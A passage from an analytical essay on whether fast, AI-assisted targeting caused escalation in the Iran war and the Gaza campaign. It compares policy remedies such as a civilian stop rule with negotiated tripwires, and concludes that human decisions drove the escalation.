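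The proposed remedies changed too. Flash war writers wanted a circuit breaker to stop two armed forces at once. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* calls for a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would not stop two navies' automatic guns from firing on each other, but a government could adopt it alone, without trusting a rival. That makes it much more practical than the tripwires that the American AI commission wanted to negotiate with Russia and China.

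### Escalation in the Iran war

Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council in November that new military technology increases the risks of escalation and miscalculation. He represents a party to the war, and his general warning is not evidence that either occurred.

The known course of the war suggests that human decisions drove the escalation. Trump ordered the attack, and Israeli missiles killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, which was an enormous but deliberate escalation. The Minab strike was unintended, but it came after the war had begun, and no public evidence shows that it changed what Iran did next. Showing that machine speed caused escalation would require evidence that leaders had not meant to authorize a strike, or had no time to consider it, and that the other side responded to it by escalating. Such evidence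 could exist in classified records.

One account from Gaza suggests a different process, in which fast targeting leads the people running a campaign to widen it. An officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. During the Iran war, Cooper reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, which could create the same temptation to look for less important targets.

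The fast campaign also failed to end the war. Warden had placed leaders at the center of his five rings, and the attackers killed the most important leader and struck 1,000 targets within a day. Nine months later, under Khamenei's son, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, speed may encourage war by making it look short and easy, though nobody outside the administration can say whether this influenced Trump's decision to attack.
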